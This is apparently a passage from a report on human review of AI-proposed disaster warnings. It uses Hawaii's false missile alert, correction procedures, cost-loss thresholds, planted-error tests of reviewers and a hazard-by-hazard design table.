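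Requiring a colleague's approval would probably have prevented Hawaii's false missile alert. Nicole McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC, in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, that only the officer at the terminal had mistaken the drill for an attack. The others had heard the word "exercise", so they were unlikely to repeat his mistake. A colleague who had also misheard the recording would have been a much weaker check.

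Within weeks of the false alert, the state agency required two people to activate or verify both tests and real missile alerts, suspended drills, and added a command for cancelling an alert within seconds, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The agency estimated that a missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to arrive and that the public would have 12 to 15 minutes' warning. If a second officer in the same room takes 30 seconds to verify an alert, that uses about 4 per cent of the warning time. Hawaii can do this because it staffs its warning point day and night, whereas most county offices would have to wake somebody up.

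McGinnis recommended two-person approval only for high-impact alerts that affect a large share of the population. Some broadcasters had not relayed the false alert because their equipment was not set to forward such messages automatically, and she testified that this would be corrected. Fewer people should then miss a real warning, but the next false one will also reach more people.

In December 2019, Congress directed FEMA to set minimum requirements for alerting authorities, including requirements for alerts started by one person. The law, now in the US Code's *Integrated public alert and warning system* (2020), didn't itself require a second person. It gave the federal government the main authority to send missile alerts and required FEMA to report every false alert to Congress within 15 days. The FCC separately requires broadcasters and other participants to report false alerts within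 24 hours of discovering them, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*. The 2019 provision requires no similar report about late or missing warnings. An official who already fears blame for false alarms might reasonably conclude that holding back is safer for her career.

For floods, requiring two approvals usually protects against the less serious error, an unnecessary warning. The county could instead let one person send a warning and require two people to block it. If two reviewers each make mistakes as often as the original one, and independently of each other, the results for 1,000 situations are as follows.

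| Who can block a proposed warning | Correct warnings | Missed warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16.2 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Either of two reviewers | 14.6 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Two reviewers who both agree | 17.8 | 2.2 | 17.6 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before blocking a warning removes nearly two thirds of the AI's 49 false alarms and adds only 0.2 missed floods to the AI's 2. This rule costs less than using a single reviewer or the AI alone when a missed flood costs between about 6 and 175 times as much as a warning, a range that probably covers most dangerous floods. The advantage shrinks if the reviewers tend to misjudge the same floods. They also need to work at the same time, because consulting them in turn would double the delay.

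### Making a warning easier to issue than to cancel

The cost-loss rule implies some difference between the thresholds for issuing and cancelling an order. Suppose an evacuation costs 100 units, 80 to move people out and 20 to keep them out overnight, and a flood would cost 2,000 if they were at home. The county should order the evacuation if the chance of a flood is at least 5 per cent. Once people have left, the 80 units have been spent and keeping people away costs only 20, so the order should stand until the chance falls below 1 per cent. If a new report lowers the chance to 3 per cent, the county should therefore continue an evacuation already under way, even though it should not start one.

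A county could let any trained duty officer issue a warning but require stronger evidence to withdraw it, such as a falling gauge and a report from somebody at the river. This would also prevent an office from cancelling and reissuing an order each time the forecast changes. However, one officer's mistake can alert everyone, as happened in Hawaii, so the rule suits hazards for which a false alarm does fairly little harm.

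An alert sent by mistake needs the opposite treatment. When an officer has sent a drill as a real alert, the hazard is no more likely than usual, and every minute of delay in correcting the alert does harm. *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2018) gives a timeline of how slowly Hawaii corrected its alert.

| Time | What happened |
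|---|---|
| 8.07 am | The false alert goes out |
| 8.12 am | The state cancels it, which stops further transmission |
| 8.26 am | The state phones FEMA for advice and leaves a message |
| 8.30 am | It phones again and reaches someone |
| 8.45 am | It sends a message saying that the alert was false |

The cancellation stopped the alert from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. Staff knew they didn't need FEMA's permission to send a correction, but they wanted advice on which type of message to use. Their drill checklist also had no procedure for correcting a false alert. Three days later, Japan's public broadcaster mistakenly sent its own missile alert, as PBS's *FEMA says Hawaii didn’t need approval to retract missile alert* mentions, and corrected it in about five minutes.

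Other authorities had worse tools. By July 2018, FEMA had approved alerting software from 23 suppliers without requiring it to let users preview or cancel a message. The city of Monterey Park, California, accidentally sent a test as a live alert and could not use its software to cancel it. FEMA accepted the inspector general's recommendation to include preview and cancel functions in its agreements with alerting authorities. An agency should write a correction in advance and let one officer send it alone whenever the original message was a mistake. It would then need two people or a field report only to end a warning that the evidence once justified.

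### Asking for less when confidence is low

An uncertain official doesn't have to choose between an evacuation and silence. She can ask for something cheaper. Suppose that telling people to keep off the creek roads costs 1 unit and would prevent 100 units of loss in a flood, while evacuating them costs another 20 and would prevent another 200. Each step is worthwhile when

chance of a flood > extra cost / extra loss prevented

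The road message makes sense above 1 per cent and the evacuation above 10 per cent. At 4 per cent, the county should tell people to stay off the roads and keep watching the forecast.

Advice this easy to follow may protect many people, because most flood deaths occur among people travelling outdoors, as Tran, Huan and colleagues note in *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision-Making and Community Actions*. They argue that flood warning systems now fail more in communication, decisions and public response than in forecasting. They want forecasters to include uncertainty in warnings and to shape warnings around the choices people face. Their paper sets out a plan for such a system but does not test one.

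Graded messages fail when people hear the grade and miss the instruction. In 2013, forecasters accurately predicted Typhoon Haiyan's landfall in the Philippines two days ahead, but Tran and colleagues recount that many residents did not understand the term "storm surge". The word "voluntary" caused similar trouble in Montecito. Each household has to work out how to respond to a "yellow flood alert", which is unnecessary when the message is "Do not drive on Creek Road tonight, and sleep upstairs".

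An official can also use a mild warning to avoid ordering an evacuation that is needed. The agency could give each mild warning an expiry time, say an hour, by which the reviewer must raise, renew or withdraw it. But residents would probably tire of frequent renewals.

### A second opinion that adds something

Hawaii's staff sought two outside opinions on the morning of the false alert. US Pacific Command, which monitors missile launches, verified that there was no threat, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*. Staff had this answer within minutes, but they also phoned FEMA for advice on the correction, which helped to delay it by more than half an hour. FEMA had no separate knowledge of the danger. Its alert programme had 24 full-time staff supporting 1,030 alerting authorities, and they couldn't tell from a message whether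 it was a mistake.

An agency should choose its second adviser by what the adviser can observe. This might be an engineer who can see the dam, or a forecaster who uses different gauges from the flood model. CERF's trigger for cyclones in Haiti uses the US National Hurricane Center's official track, which Haiti's own weather unit confirms, and a rainfall forecast from the University of California, Santa Barbara. These three sources are less independent than they appear. The Haitian unit's confirmation largely repeats the American forecast, and the rainfall forecast draws on a US global weather model that hurricane forecasters also consult.

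The rule for combining sources matters as much as the sources themselves. Requiring all of them to cross a threshold lets one poor forecast block the warning, while accepting any one of them causes more false alarms. With two sources, a reasonable compromise for a dangerous flood is to let either trigger a low-level alert but require both for an evacuation, unless someone can already see the water rising.

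When an agency consults a second office, that office can easily end up only relaying messages. In the Palisades fire of January 2025, the Los Angeles County fire and sheriff's departments identified areas to evacuate and told an emergency management official at the command post, who phoned or texted a colleague elsewhere. OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that the county's review described the process as slow and convoluted. The second office in such a chain adds delay and a chance of copying errors, but usually no new information about the fire. The agency can limit the wait by setting a deadline for the second opinion and deciding in advance to send the warning if no answer has come by then.

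### How to test a reviewer

An agency that keeps human approval can test how well it works by planting errors in an exercise. Staff take past storms with known outcomes and alter some of the AI's proposals. They might remove a needed warning, move a flood to the wrong creek, freeze a gauge's reading or leave the address out of an alert. The reviewer then works through the altered proposals, mixed with sound ones, in the time she would have during a real storm.

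A test with planted errors also needs sound proposals, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted false alarm. The agency therefore has to count the good warnings she blocks as well. The planted errors also need to be where she wouldn't naturally look. In Faas and colleagues' marking workshops, some participants preferred to focus on borderline answers. A reviewer with the same habit might do well on doubtful cases but miss a flood in a case the AI had confidently rated as safe.

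Small exercises can be badly misleading. The table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for a reviewer's true catch rate, the range of rates consistent with the result, if the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the planted errors.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Plausible true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49 to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58 to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67 to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71 to 87% |
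| 200 | 160 | 74 to 85% |

With ten errors, the agency can't distinguish a reviewer who misses half of them from one who misses almost none. The number it needs for a margin of error m is roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected catch rate. For a rate near 80 per cent and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 62. For a margin of 5 points it is about 246. A monthly exercise with five planted errors would take just over a year to reach 62, and longer if the agency wanted a separate figure for each kind of error. To show that a new screen or training course had raised the catch rate from 60 to 80 per cent, it would need about 80 errors before the change and 80 after.

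Few counties can manage that alone, but several could share one set of test storms and pool their results. This would give a good estimate for the average reviewer, but not for individual reviewers. The counties should also report missed floods separately from wording errors, since reviewers could score well overall just by spotting missing addresses.

A catch rate doesn't show whether review improves the warnings. To find out, the agency has to run the same storms three ways, with the AI alone, with a person who can't see the AI's output, and with both together. Nobody should handle the same storm twice, because they might remember the answer. Suppose the set contains 20 floods. The AI alone warns of 16 in time, and the person alone warns of 13. Together they warn of 17, but joint review takes 12 minutes, which leaves families too little time to get out in three of those floods, so only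 14 of the warnings protect people. An agency that didn't measure delay would have concluded that the reviewer helped. With only 20 floods, the gap between 16 and 14 could be chance, so the agency should test more floods before it changes anything.

The easiest way to measure delay is to record the time of each step, from the AI's proposal to the warning's arrival on a test phone. In the Eaton fire, commanders asked for evacuation messages at about 3 am and the county's emergency office sent them at 3:25 am, according to Los Angeles County. A two-minute review would have made little difference to that delay of roughly 25 minutes, and time stamps would have shown which steps took the most time. The slowest tenth of cases needs particular attention because the average delay can look acceptable even when one warning in ten comes too late.

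The agency's record of real decisions should also give the reviewer's reason for each change, such as "Blocked, deputy reports low water at 2.10 am", so that a colleague can check the decision later.

Exercises need their own safeguards, as officials in Hawaii learned. McGinnis recommended running them in a closed system, such as FEMA's test laboratory, with live and test screens clearly separated. Staff can still run an exercise at 3 am without telling the reviewer the date in advance, as long as nothing she presses can send an alert to the public.

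### Choosing a design for each hazard

An agency will usually need to combine several of these designs and adapt them to its own staff. The pairings below follow from the arguments and cases above, and an agency should test them before relying on them.

| Hazard | Lead time | Cost of a false alarm | Quality of data | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Seconds | Low | Good where sensors are dense, with frequent events | Automatic alert at a pre-agreed trigger, and a correction ready to send |
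| Tornado | About 10 minutes | Low to moderate | Good radar, but uncertain for each storm | One forecaster issues the warning, and colleagues check it afterwards |
| Missile | 12 to 15 minutes | High | Separate military confirmation | Two people already on duty, and a correction that one can send |
| Dam failure | Up to an hour | High | Few past failures to learn from | Pre-agreed trigger, with a two-minute call to someone at the dam and a warning if nobody answers |
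| Flash flood on a small creek | Minutes to a few hours | Low for road advice, high for evacuation | Often poor or missing | Mild message unless someone objects, then evacuation on a gauge reading or local report |
| Wildfire near homes | Minutes to hours | High | Good cameras, but smoke and wind can disrupt them | Evacuation zones and triggers agreed in advance, which field commanders can activate directly |
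| Large river flood | Half a day or more | High | Usually good, except in record floods | Graded messages, a second opinion from separate data, and a reviewer who can also warn unprompted |
| Hurricane | Days | Very high | Several models with long records | Staged triggers for preparation, then a decision by officials with expert forecasters |
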